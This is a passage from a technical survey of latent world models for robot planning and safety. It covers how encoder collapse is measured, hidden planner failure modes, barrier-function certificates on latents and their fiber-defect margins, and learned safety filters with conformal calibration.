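Random distances would fail the distinguishability test half the time, so LeWorldModel's 45.5 percent is close to guessing. Its latents still held information about the block's pose, though, since a linear probe predicted the pose from them with an $R^2$ of 0.78. The physical distance also depends on how Zeng and colleagues scaled and combined the variables, so an encoder that keeps all of them with different weights would fail some comparisons.

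To connect the rates to decisions, they replayed three failed plans from the same simulator states:

- In the invariance case, a checker pattern covered the images and the robot failed. When they removed the pattern for the first round of planning only, the robot succeeded.
- In the distinguishability case, the chosen plan left the block 10 cm from its goal, while another plan that the search had already considered brought it within 1.5 cm. Even with the real final images, the encoder gave the worse outcome the lower cost, 207 against 345.
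- In the counterfactual case, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, with a cost of 227 for the failed plan and 81 for a successful one. But the forward model had predicted costs of 3 and 55, so the planner favored the plan that failed.

PhyLatent adds five training terms to LeWorldModel, one of which trains the latents to predict the physical state recorded by the simulator. Success on the cube task rose from 69.7 to 81.7 percent, and the average over four tasks rose from 79.9 to 86.5 percent. With the physical-state term alone, success on the cube task reached 80.7 percent, so most of the gain on that task came from labels that a robot's recordings may not include. The sensorimotor model, which needs no such labels, reached 83.7 percent.

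Lower collapse rates didn't always bring better planning. On Reacher, distinguishability failures fell from 47.6 to 33.5 percent while planning success stayed at 82 percent. The rates also combine many variables, so a model could have a low overall rate and still lose the one variable that matters for safety.

### What planning success and failure can hide

A planner can fail because of the way it scores plans, even if its world model is good. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026) studies planners that optimize a plan of $H$ steps but carry out only the first $K$ before planning again. The usual score compares the goal with the predicted state at step $H$, even though the agent replans before it gets there. Suppose $H$ is 10, $K$ is 5 and the goal is 5 steps away. A plan to wait for five steps and then move to the goal gets a perfect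 score. The agent waits for five steps, then plans again and may repeat this forever.

Scoring the predicted state at step $K$ fixed planning on Push-T and TwoRoom, and summing a cost over all steps helped on a broader set of tasks. On a navigation task where the direct route is misleading, planning with the best single latent cost succeeded only 26.5 percent of the time. A system that used waypoints and a local controller reached between 78.8 and 92.7 percent, so the first figure alone would have made a usable latent look poor.

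*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related failure on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. Planning failed when the target lay beyond the end of the predicted rollout, even with perfect predictions from the real simulator instead of the world model. But Singh's planner predicted only 25 steps ahead and reached goals 100 steps away once its cost function ranked distant states correctly.

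A known solution can reveal why a plan failed. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner's own cost function to score a sequence of actions known to work. If that sequence has a lower cost than every plan the search tried, the search missed a better-scoring plan. Otherwise, the model ranked a bad plan too highly.

On Jia and colleagues' Push-T development tasks, the known solution had a smaller latent distance than the plan the search found in 17 of 20 failures, which suggests that the search was at fault. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a smaller distance. The latent distance separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when it was computed from images of the real outcomes, but only 0.54 when it was computed from predicted outcomes. The latent distance was therefore sound, and the predictions were at fault. Averaging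 the actions of similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

Success can be just as misleading, because replanning can make up for poor choices, as it did for Zhang and Li on PointMaze. With their smaller search, they also measured how far the top-ranked plan fell short of the best one available, on a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for a random one. Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones reduced this shortfall from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. So better predictions would help on PointMaze, but Push-T needs a better latent distance.

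### Testing by transfer

A designer who wants to add a hazard after training, using a few labeled examples, needs a latent that makes the right generalization easy to learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests sequence models for this by fine-tuning a model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then checking whether it treats inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently.

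The researchers trained one model to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance between planet and sun. A model given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

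The comparison is somewhat unfair to the orbit model, because its training data contained little information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. Mass affects the force on a planet but hardly affects its orbit. The board game Othello doesn't have this problem, because the list of moves determines the board. Models trained on Othello games nearly always predicted legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Training to predict the next move had favored the distinctions between boards that were needed for that prediction.

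On the Othello datasets with random labels, a pretrained transformer gave matching answers for games that led to the same board 70 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an untrained one, but pretraining made recurrent networks more consistent. Models that scored better on this test also tended to do better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. These models don't plan, so the results don't show how a robot's world model would transfer, but an engineer could run the same test on that model's latents with hazard labels.

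### A test for one hazard

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a cart's world model can keep a load from tilting more than 10 degrees. The following tests require a simulator that can save and restore its state. They check the information at each stage from the camera to the plan, so the earliest failure shows where to begin repairs.

1. Matched scenes. Render several hundred pairs of images that are identical except that the load tilts by 5 degrees in one and 15 in the other. If a classifier can't tell the images apart, the cart needs another camera or sensor. If it can, but the two latents are the same, the encoder has merged a safe state with an unsafe one and needs retraining. If the latents differ less than they do after a harmless change of lighting, latent distance is a poor measure of danger, although a probe may still find the tilt.

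2. Probes on encoded latents. Train a linear and a nonlinear probe to read the tilt, and test them in rooms that supplied no training data. If only the nonlinear probe works, the planner's safety check must be nonlinear too. If both work only in familiar rooms, they may be relying on something that happened to accompany the tilt there. If both fail everywhere although the paired latents differ, try more labels and a larger probe, then retrain the encoder with a loss for the tilt.

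3. Probes on imagined latents. Let the model predict 1, 5 and 15 steps ahead under known actions, and label each prediction with the simulator's true tilt at that moment. Test the existing probes and new ones trained on imagined latents. If only the new ones work, the information has survived in another form, and the safety check should train on imagined latents. If neither works, the forward model has probably lost the tilt, unless chance events made it unpredictable. Repeated simulator runs from the same state can rule that out. Also train a probe that receives only the actions. If it does just as well, the result doesn't show that the latent carries the tilt forward.

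4. Counterfactual actions. Save a state in which the load tilts by 8 degrees, then run a gentle correction and a sharp turn from it with the same random events. Suppose the sharp turn tips the load and the encoded real outcomes show this, but the two predictions are nearly identical. The forward model is then underusing the action, and it needs more varied actions in its data or a training term that makes it respond to them.

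5. Closed-loop trials. Run the whole planner in the simulator and record the largest tilt at any moment, as well as whether the load arrives. If the load tips, give the planner's scoring rule a plan that is known to be safe. If the rule prefers the safe plan, the search needs improvement. If it prefers the plan that tipped the load, score the real outcomes of both plans. A correct ranking there points to the forward model, and a wrong one to the encoder or the cost.

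If no load tips in 300 independent trials, the true tipping rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and it could be higher in conditions that the trials didn't include.

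## When a safety guarantee on the latent holds in the world

A certificate can rule out rare accidents that closed-loop trials might miss. It is a function of the latent whose non-negative value guarantees that the true state is safe, for every state the system can reach. Control theory has a standard way to prove such guarantees when the controller has access to the true state. When the controller has only the latent, the proof must also show that what holds for latents holds for the true states they represent.

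### Barrier functions

Let $h(s)$ measure how safe the state $s$ is. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative in the failure set. For a cart that must not hit a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall in meters.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual method. In its simplest form, $h$ is a control barrier function if in every state some action satisfies

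$$\dot h\ge-\alpha\,h ,$$

where the dot marks the rate of change over time and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Suppose the controller sets the cart's speed directly and $\alpha=2$ per second. The cart may then approach the wall at up to 2 meters per second from a meter away, but only at 0.2 meters per second from 10 centimeters away. If every action obeys the inequality, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a cart that starts on the safe side remains there.

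At run time, a safety filter accepts the planner's action if that action satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

Finding a barrier function for a system with many variables is computationally hard, and some hazards, such as a spill, are difficult to express in physical variables. Both problems are reasons to build the barrier on a latent.

### From the latent to the true state

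*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier on the latent protects the true system if two conditions hold. The barrier is a function $\phi(z)$ of the latent that satisfies the barrier inequality according to the forward model.

The first is a margin for the model's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between how fast the latent really moves and how fast the model predicts it will move, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. The true rate of change of $\phi$ can then be worse than predicted by at most $L\varepsilon$:

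$$\dot\phi\ge-\alpha\,\phi-L\varepsilon .$$

If $\phi$ drops to $-L\varepsilon/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and $\phi$ can't fall any further. The barrier can therefore fall below zero by as much as $L\varepsilon/\alpha$, and the designer has to leave that much margin before the unsafe region begins.

The second requirement is that no unsafe state maps to a latent in the certified region. The set of states that map to a latent is called its fiber. If a fiber contains even one unsafe state, the certified region must exclude that latent, which also excludes every safe state in the fiber.

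Lutkus and colleagues tested the guarantee on two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, for the position and heading of each car. The encoder keeps only three, for the cars' relative position and the controlled car's heading. The latent model omits a disturbance of up to 1 unit of speed, so $\varepsilon=1$. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=2$, the margin is 0.5, so the filter has to aim for a distance of 5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the cars together, yet the controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other.

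This encoder discards where on the map the cars are, which has no effect on the distance between them. All the states that it maps to the same latent are therefore equally safe. Lutkus and colleagues designed the encoder by hand, and a learned one may not have this property.

Margins for model error are also used outside latent models. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, use one to transfer a barrier from a simple point-mass model to a full quadrotor model.

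For a learned latent, the required margin can be too large to be practical. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that compresses 16 state variables into eight for a simulated quadrotor that had to carry a hanging load through a gate. Their filter checked three latent barriers against every state compatible with the sensor error. It got the load through in all five test scenarios, compared with one out of five when it checked only the best estimate of the state. But the results don't amount to a proof, because the filter reserved only 0.36 for model error in its barrier for vertical clearance, and the largest measured error would have required about 2.69. The margins for the other two barriers were also too small. Most of the shortfall came from extreme swings of the load near the limits of the training data.

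*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses a latent model that predicts a set of possible next latents, because two states that share a latent now may have different ones a step later. The paper also restricts the encoder to a special kind of network, which makes it possible to translate the unsafe regions into the latent space reliably. The method produced guarantees for a system with 26 variables, but it can't be applied to an ordinary pretrained encoder.

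### A danger that no monitor can detect

An accurate forward model doesn't ensure that the states on a fiber are equally safe. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, demonstrate this with a system of two variables. The encoder sees $x$ and discards $y$:

$$\dot x=a,\qquad \dot y=x-k\,y,\qquad z=x .$$

The action is $a$, and $k$ determines whether the hidden variable settles ($k>0$) or grows on its own ($k<0$). True safety is $h=1-x-0.5y$, so a large $y$ is dangerous. The forward model $\dot z=a$ is exact, and the latent barrier $\phi(z)=1-z$ satisfies the barrier inequality whenever the filter enforces it.

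Now suppose $k=-1$, $x$ starts at 0 and no action is taken. If $y$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and $h=1$ forever. If $y$ starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01e^{t}$, and $h=1-0.005e^{t}$ becomes negative after about 5.3 seconds. In both runs, the latent and the model's error stay at 0 and the barrier stays at 1.

Three conditions together produce this failure:

- The hidden variable never affects the latent, either immediately or later.
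- The hidden variable is unstable.
- True safety falls without limit along the fiber, so the reachable states that share a latent include some with arbitrarily low $h$.

A certificate has to assign the latent 0 a single number no higher than the true safety of any reachable state with that latent. Under the third condition, no such number exists. Because of the first two conditions, a small range of starting states can lead to this situation, and it goes unnoticed.

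If the first condition fails, past latents may reveal the hidden variable. With $\dot x=a+c\,y$, for example, a program could calculate $y=(\dot z-a)/c$. But when $c=0.01$, any error in measuring $\dot z$ is a hundred times larger in the estimate of $y$. If the second condition fails, $y$ is stable and stays bounded as long as $x$ does.

A monitor that reads latents and actions can't detect the failure, because it receives identical inputs in both runs and must raise the alarm in both or in neither. This applies to a monitor with perfect memory, a group of models that vote, and a check of the model's prediction error. The example is consistent with Lutkus and colleagues' theorem, because every fiber here contains an unsafe state, so the theorem can't certify any latent.

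The same thing can happen with a pole balanced on a cart. Suppose the cart must stay on a track that extends 2 meters to either side of the center, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the forward model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the pole in the same position. In one, the cart started at rest in the center. In the other, it started 1.5 meters off-center, moving at 0.5 meters per second. The latents and actions were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

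Only a different encoder or another sensor can supply the missing information. In an example from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), an ordinary camera can't show a cooking robot how hot its pan is.

Filters that know the true state can fail in a related way. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter's corrections can make variables that its constraint doesn't cover grow without limit. In Mootz and colleagues' example, the state becomes unsafe even though the controller does nothing.

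Without the third condition, a certificate becomes possible again. Replace true safety with

$$h=1-x-0.5\tanh(y).$$

Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the hidden variable $y$ can lower $h$ by at most 0.5, however large it grows. Then $\phi(z)=0.5-z$ is never higher than $h$, so keeping $z$ at or below 0.5 guarantees safety. The encoder still can't see $y$, and $y$ is still unstable, but the designer can allow for the most it can lower $h$.

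### A floor on true safety

Mootz and colleagues turn this idea into a general bound. On each fiber, they choose one reachable state as a reference, $s_z$. The fiber defect is the furthest that true safety can drop below the reference among reachable states with the same latent:

$$D(z)=\sup_{s}\,\big[h(s_z)-h(s)\big].$$

It is zero if all of these states are equally safe. The barrier must also be calibrated, which means that it never overstates the safety of the reference state: $\phi(z)\le h(s_z)$. The bound then follows in three steps:

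1. By the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, a barrier that starts at or above $-L\varepsilon/\alpha$ stays there.
2. By calibration, the reference state on the current fiber has $h(s_z)\ge\phi(z)$.
3. By the definition of the defect, the true state has $h(s)\ge h(s_z)-D(z)$.

Together these give

$$h(s)\;\ge\;\phi(z)-D(z)\;\ge\;-\Big(\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber.

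The floor on the right is negative whenever either margin is positive, so it only limits how unsafe the state can become. To guarantee $h\ge0$, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier, $\phi-(L\varepsilon/\alpha+\bar D)$. This barrier can drop to $-L\varepsilon/\alpha$, where $\phi$ equals $\bar D$, just enough to cover the defect. The designer must check the barrier inequality again for the stricter barrier, because the robot may not be able to turn back in time at the new boundary.

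In the two-variable system, the defect depends on the stability of the hidden variable. Suppose $x$ stays at 0.5, the controller takes no action, and $y$ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. With $k=0.8$, $y$ moves toward $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds 0.8. The barrier is $1-0.5=0.5$. If the reference state has $y=0$, the defect is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The model is exact, so the other margin is zero and true safety is at least $0.5-0.4=0.1$. A run that starts at $y=0.8$ begins at exactly this value.

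| Stability $k$ | Upper limit of $y$ | Barrier reading | Fiber defect | Floor on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The barrier reading is the same in every row. The first row also shows the benefit of counting only reachable states, as Mootz and colleagues do. The fiber includes unsafe states with very large $y$. None of them can occur, but a rule that no unsafe state may share the latent would still count them and so certify nothing.

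Computing the defect exactly requires knowing which states are reachable. Mootz and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for hidden variables that settle down. If these variables start within $V_0$ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least $k$, and the visible part of the system drives them with a strength of at most $\kappa$, then they stay within $V_0+\kappa/k$ of zero. Two states on the same fiber are therefore at most $2(V_0+\kappa/k)$ apart. In the first row of the table, $V_0=0.8$ and $\kappa=0.5$, which gives a bound of 1.425 on a defect whose true value is 0.4. The bound proves that the defect is finite but is too loose to show that the state is safe.

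### The exact condition in linear systems

For linear systems, a yes-or-no test determines whether the defect is finite. Let the state follow $\dot s=As+Ba$, let the latent be a linear function of the state, and let $h$ be a linear function of the state plus a constant. The designer finds the directions in the state space that never show up in the latent, however long the system runs. Motion along some of these directions dies out by itself, and motion along others grows. Safety is detectable through the encoder if $h$ doesn't depend on any of the growing directions.

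Mootz and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, every calibrated barrier carries over to the true system with a finite margin, and that if it fails, no continuous certificate exists. They assume that the visible part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded, and that every hidden direction either clearly grows or clearly dies out. For the negative result, they also assume that the starting states include a small region around some run whose safety value doesn't rise without limit.

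The proof of the negative result compares that run with two others, which start slightly to either side of it along a growing hidden direction $d$. All three produce the same latents and therefore the same actions. After a time $t$, the safety of the two outer runs differs from that of the middle one by

$$\pm\,\eta\,w^{\top}e^{At}d ,$$

where $\eta$ is the small initial offset and $w$ contains the weights of the state variables in $h$. If $h$ depends on the growing directions, $d$ can be chosen so that this difference becomes arbitrarily large. One of the two runs must then become arbitrarily unsafe.

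This condition is weaker than the one that Toso and colleagues proved necessary for stabilization, which requires that the latent hide no growing direction. Suppose a latent contains a cart's position but not the unstable tilt of its load. If the only safety rule is that the cart must stay on its track, a certificate can exist and remain correct even as the load falls off, because the guarantee covers only the hazard that the designer wrote into $h$.

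A finite margin can also be too large to be useful. Suppose the latent contains the tilt but not the position, which decays on its own. If the cart can be up to 2 meters from the center and a bystander stands 1 meter from the center, then $h=1-w$, where $w$ is now the cart's position. With the center as the reference, the defect is 2. A calibrated barrier can't exceed 1, which is less than the defect, so the filter can never certify that the bystander is safe.

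Training may not produce an encoder that passes either test. For linear systems, *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) proves that predicting latents can lose unstable directions, no matter how many steps ahead the model predicts. Reconstructing the true states from predictions over enough steps preserves what stabilization needs, if the latent is large enough. In a simulation of a flexible arm with 40 state variables, a controller based on reconstruction returned the arm upright, while with latent prediction alone the arm hit the ground within half a second.

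### Two margins for learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues also estimated both margins for learned encoders. They returned to the cart and pole and trained small networks to compress its four variables into two, using 40 recordings of an expert controller. All the networks learned to predict how the latent moves and to imitate the expert's actions. Half also had a safety readout, a training term that required a linear function of the latent to recover the cart's position. They trained each version with 30 random seeds.

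The two versions imitated the expert equally well. The cart left the track when controlled from one plain encoder's latent, so the comparison of margins excludes that encoder.

| Measurement | Plain encoder | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Model error, average and range | 0.96 (0.23 to 2.27) | 1.29 (0.38 to 3.49) |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
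| Encoders with a non-vacuous bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is non-vacuous here if the two margins add up to less than the barrier's highest value, so that at least some latents could count as safe. The barrier can't exceed 1. For the plain encoders, the average margin for model error (0.195) and the median defect (0.803) add up to 0.998, which leaves almost no room below that maximum even before calibration lowers the barrier. For the encoders with a readout, the same sum is about 0.38, which would leave a certified zone of at most about 1.2 meters on either side of the center of a track that extends 2 meters each way.

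The encoders with a readout had a higher average model error, so an engineer who compared only model errors would have had no reason to prefer them. The average error in reading the position also does not reliably indicate the size of the defect. It was 14 centimeters for the plain encoders, but a defect of 0.8 corresponds to 1.6 meters of track. In the worst cases, a cart near the center had almost the same latent as one about 1.5 meters away.

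A larger $\alpha$ reduces the margin for model error but lets the cart approach the end of the track faster. As $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the number of readout encoders with a non-vacuous bound rose from 3 to 19, 29 and 30. The number stayed at zero for the plain encoders because $\alpha$ does not affect the defect.

All 59 encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the versions differ in what the theorem could establish about them. This matters because the excluded encoder's cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26, which should have meant that at least half a meter was left.

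None of these figures is a certificate, because Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect from recorded states and from a search along part of each fiber, and either method can give a value that is too low or too high. They didn't build a filter that enforces the stricter barrier. Their encoders received the four physical variables directly, and training used the true states and an expert with access to all of them. The theory covers encoders that compute the latent from the current state, so it doesn't yet apply to recurrent models such as Dreamer's.

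The readout also requires the designer to know in advance that the cart's position matters and to have measurements of it. A robot that learns from camera images often has only recordings labeled safe or unsafe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a follow-up on image-based world models, that calculating either margin requires the true state. If $h$ is only a yes-or-no label, the largest defect is 1 as soon as a single fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it is the same for an encoder that confuses them once and one that does so constantly.

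## Safety filters built on latent world models

A latent safety filter learns from labels that mark which images show an accident. An engineer can provide these labels even without being able to calculate the margins of a certificate. The filter comes without a proof that the robot will stay safe, but it can cover hazards that are hard to express as a formula, such as a spill.

### From labeled images to a backup policy

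Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles, a small round candy. The construction has five steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures as well as successes.
2. Label the images that show a failure, such as candy on the table.
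3. Train a classifier $\ell$ on the latents, so that $\ell(z)$ is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
4. Use the classifier and the forward model to compute a safety value $V$ and a backup policy.
5. While the robot works, predict the latent that would follow each proposed action. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

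The classifier alone would react too late. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next, even though the table is still clean. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. For a deterministic forward model, the safety value solves

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

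The safety value $V$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot will encounter from now on if it always takes the safest action. Suppose $\ell$ is 0.5 now and the safest actions lead to 0.2, then −0.3, then 0.4. The safety value is −0.3, because a later recovery can't undo a spill. The backup policy always chooses the action that leads to the highest $V$. The robot learns both the value and the policy "in imagination", meaning on futures that the forward model predicts, so it doesn't have to spill more candy.

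Latents have too many dimensions for an exact solution, so reinforcement learning approximates one, using a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Discounting makes distant failures look less serious here too. If $\ell$ is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on, the value $k$ steps before the crash is $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this value is positive 69 or more steps before the crash, so the filter counts those states as safe even though the crash is already unavoidable. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the threshold rises to about 6,900 steps.

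Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known exact solution, in which a simulated car has to steer around an obstacle. They started the car in 250 states from which it could still stay safe. The backup policy, working from images, kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, while a policy trained the same way on the true state did so in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced topplings from 36 to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent. A filter that instead limited the estimated risk of failure was hard to tune. Lowering its limit from 10 to 5 percent reduced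 topplings from 28 to 22 percent of trials, but the robot then left the task unfinished in 70 percent.

On the real robot, a policy that grasped the bag by its closed end spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only a single Skittle spilled. The filter still worked on a bag of a different color, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original, but the forward model had never learned how they move.

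### When the model predicts an escape that doesn't exist

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too restrictive or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unrecoverable if the car could avoid failure only by turning right.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found the more dangerous error. Their training data left out drives into one of two forbidden zones. When the model had to predict such a drive, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter that learns from these predictions can rate driving into the zone as safe.

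Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent, and a score $u$ measures their disagreement, corrected for randomness that more data wouldn't remove. UNISafe then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The backup policy therefore steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as from known accidents.

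In a test where no recording entered the forbidden region, the new safety value correctly classified 93 percent of the safe states and 95 percent of the unsafe ones. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43 percent. A check for unusual predicted latents identified only 56 percent of the unsafe states, because a hallucinated latent can look ordinary.

Seo and colleagues also had a simulated robot pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The robot failed in 41 percent of trials without a filter, 30 percent with the original latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened more, overriding the robot's policy about 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the original filter. A variant that didn't correct for randomness had slightly fewer failures (18 percent) but left the task unfinished in 28 percent of trials, compared with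 8 percent for UNISafe. On a real robot playing Jenga, UNISafe also reduced failures when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed.

### Hazards that the camera can't show or foresee

More varied recordings don't help if the sensors miss the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Matthew Kim, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, distinguishes two such cases. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the robot is currently violating a constraint. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has happened but give too little warning beforehand.

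To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85 percent of trials. The researchers estimated that an ordinary image removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while an infrared image removed 80 percent. Raw accuracy made the gap look smaller. A probe on ordinary images was right 87 percent of the time, but only 63 percent when safe and unsafe images were weighted equally.

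In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up on a hot plate but looks burnt in the camera image only after it leaves. The filter that learned from camera images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without the images showing it. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

The researchers addressed the wax problem by training the world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. But it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures, because the training did not add any temperature information to the ordinary images. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the wax was.

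The prediction gap involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could see rice on the plate but not in the bottle. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy left the camera-only model unchanged and changed the threshold at which the robot stops pouring.

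### What conformal calibration promises

Conformal calibration sets such a threshold using examples not used in training. Suppose a classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action with a score of at least $\tau$. The engineer collects $n$ hazardous actions and sets $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest of their scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable miss rate.

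If a new hazard comes from the same source as the collected ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The probability that it falls below $\tau$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1}\le\delta .$$

With 598 collected hazards and a target of 2 percent, $k$ is 11 and the bound is $11/599$, or 1.8 percent.

This argument holds for any score and any latent, even useless ones. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would still meet the target, but it would refuse about 98 percent of all actions, safe or unsafe. A better latent doesn't strengthen the guarantee, but it can let the filter accept more safe actions.

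The rice experiment shows how a poor latent can make a safety filter too cautious. The researchers used 50 recorded spills and a target of 12 percent to set the rule for stopping the robot. The rule stopped it whenever the predicted spill probability reached 2 percent for the camera-only model, or 24 percent for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both models let through 7 of 50 pours, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot poured in 60 percent of trials with touch but only 18 percent with the camera alone.

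The bound is an average over hazards, so a filter can meet a 2 percent target and still accept a large share of a rare kind of hazard. The bound applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a planner proposes 50 hazardous actions and the filter has an independent 2 percent chance of accepting each one, the probability that the filter accepts at least one is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64 percent. The hazards a planner proposes may also differ from those the engineer collected.

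Seo and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings, because nobody can collect examples of unseen dangers. Their guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger.

### When the model is wrong and its warning signs stay quiet

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moves 1.5 times as fast inside a slippery zone, which the training data didn't contain. The predictions of UNISafe's networks were wrong but still agreed with one another, and the car hit an obstacle.

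The car also crashed with the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026). That filter adjusts its threshold when the learned safety value differs from its training target. Both quantities depended on the same wrong model, so the difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the slippery zone.

Cao and Bansal compare the predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes from the next real image. The distance between them rose sharply once the car entered the zone. Their filter uses recent distances to set a radius $q$, and then takes the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

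$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

When the model's predictions get worse, the radius grows, this value falls and the backup policy takes over sooner. With this filter, the car avoided the obstacle.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which keeps correcting itself and so doesn't need new data to resemble the old. It starts with a target miss rate $\alpha$, where a miss is a step on which the error exceeds the radius. After each step it updates

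$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger radius. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01, so in the long run about one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search close to realistic latents, at the price of more misses.

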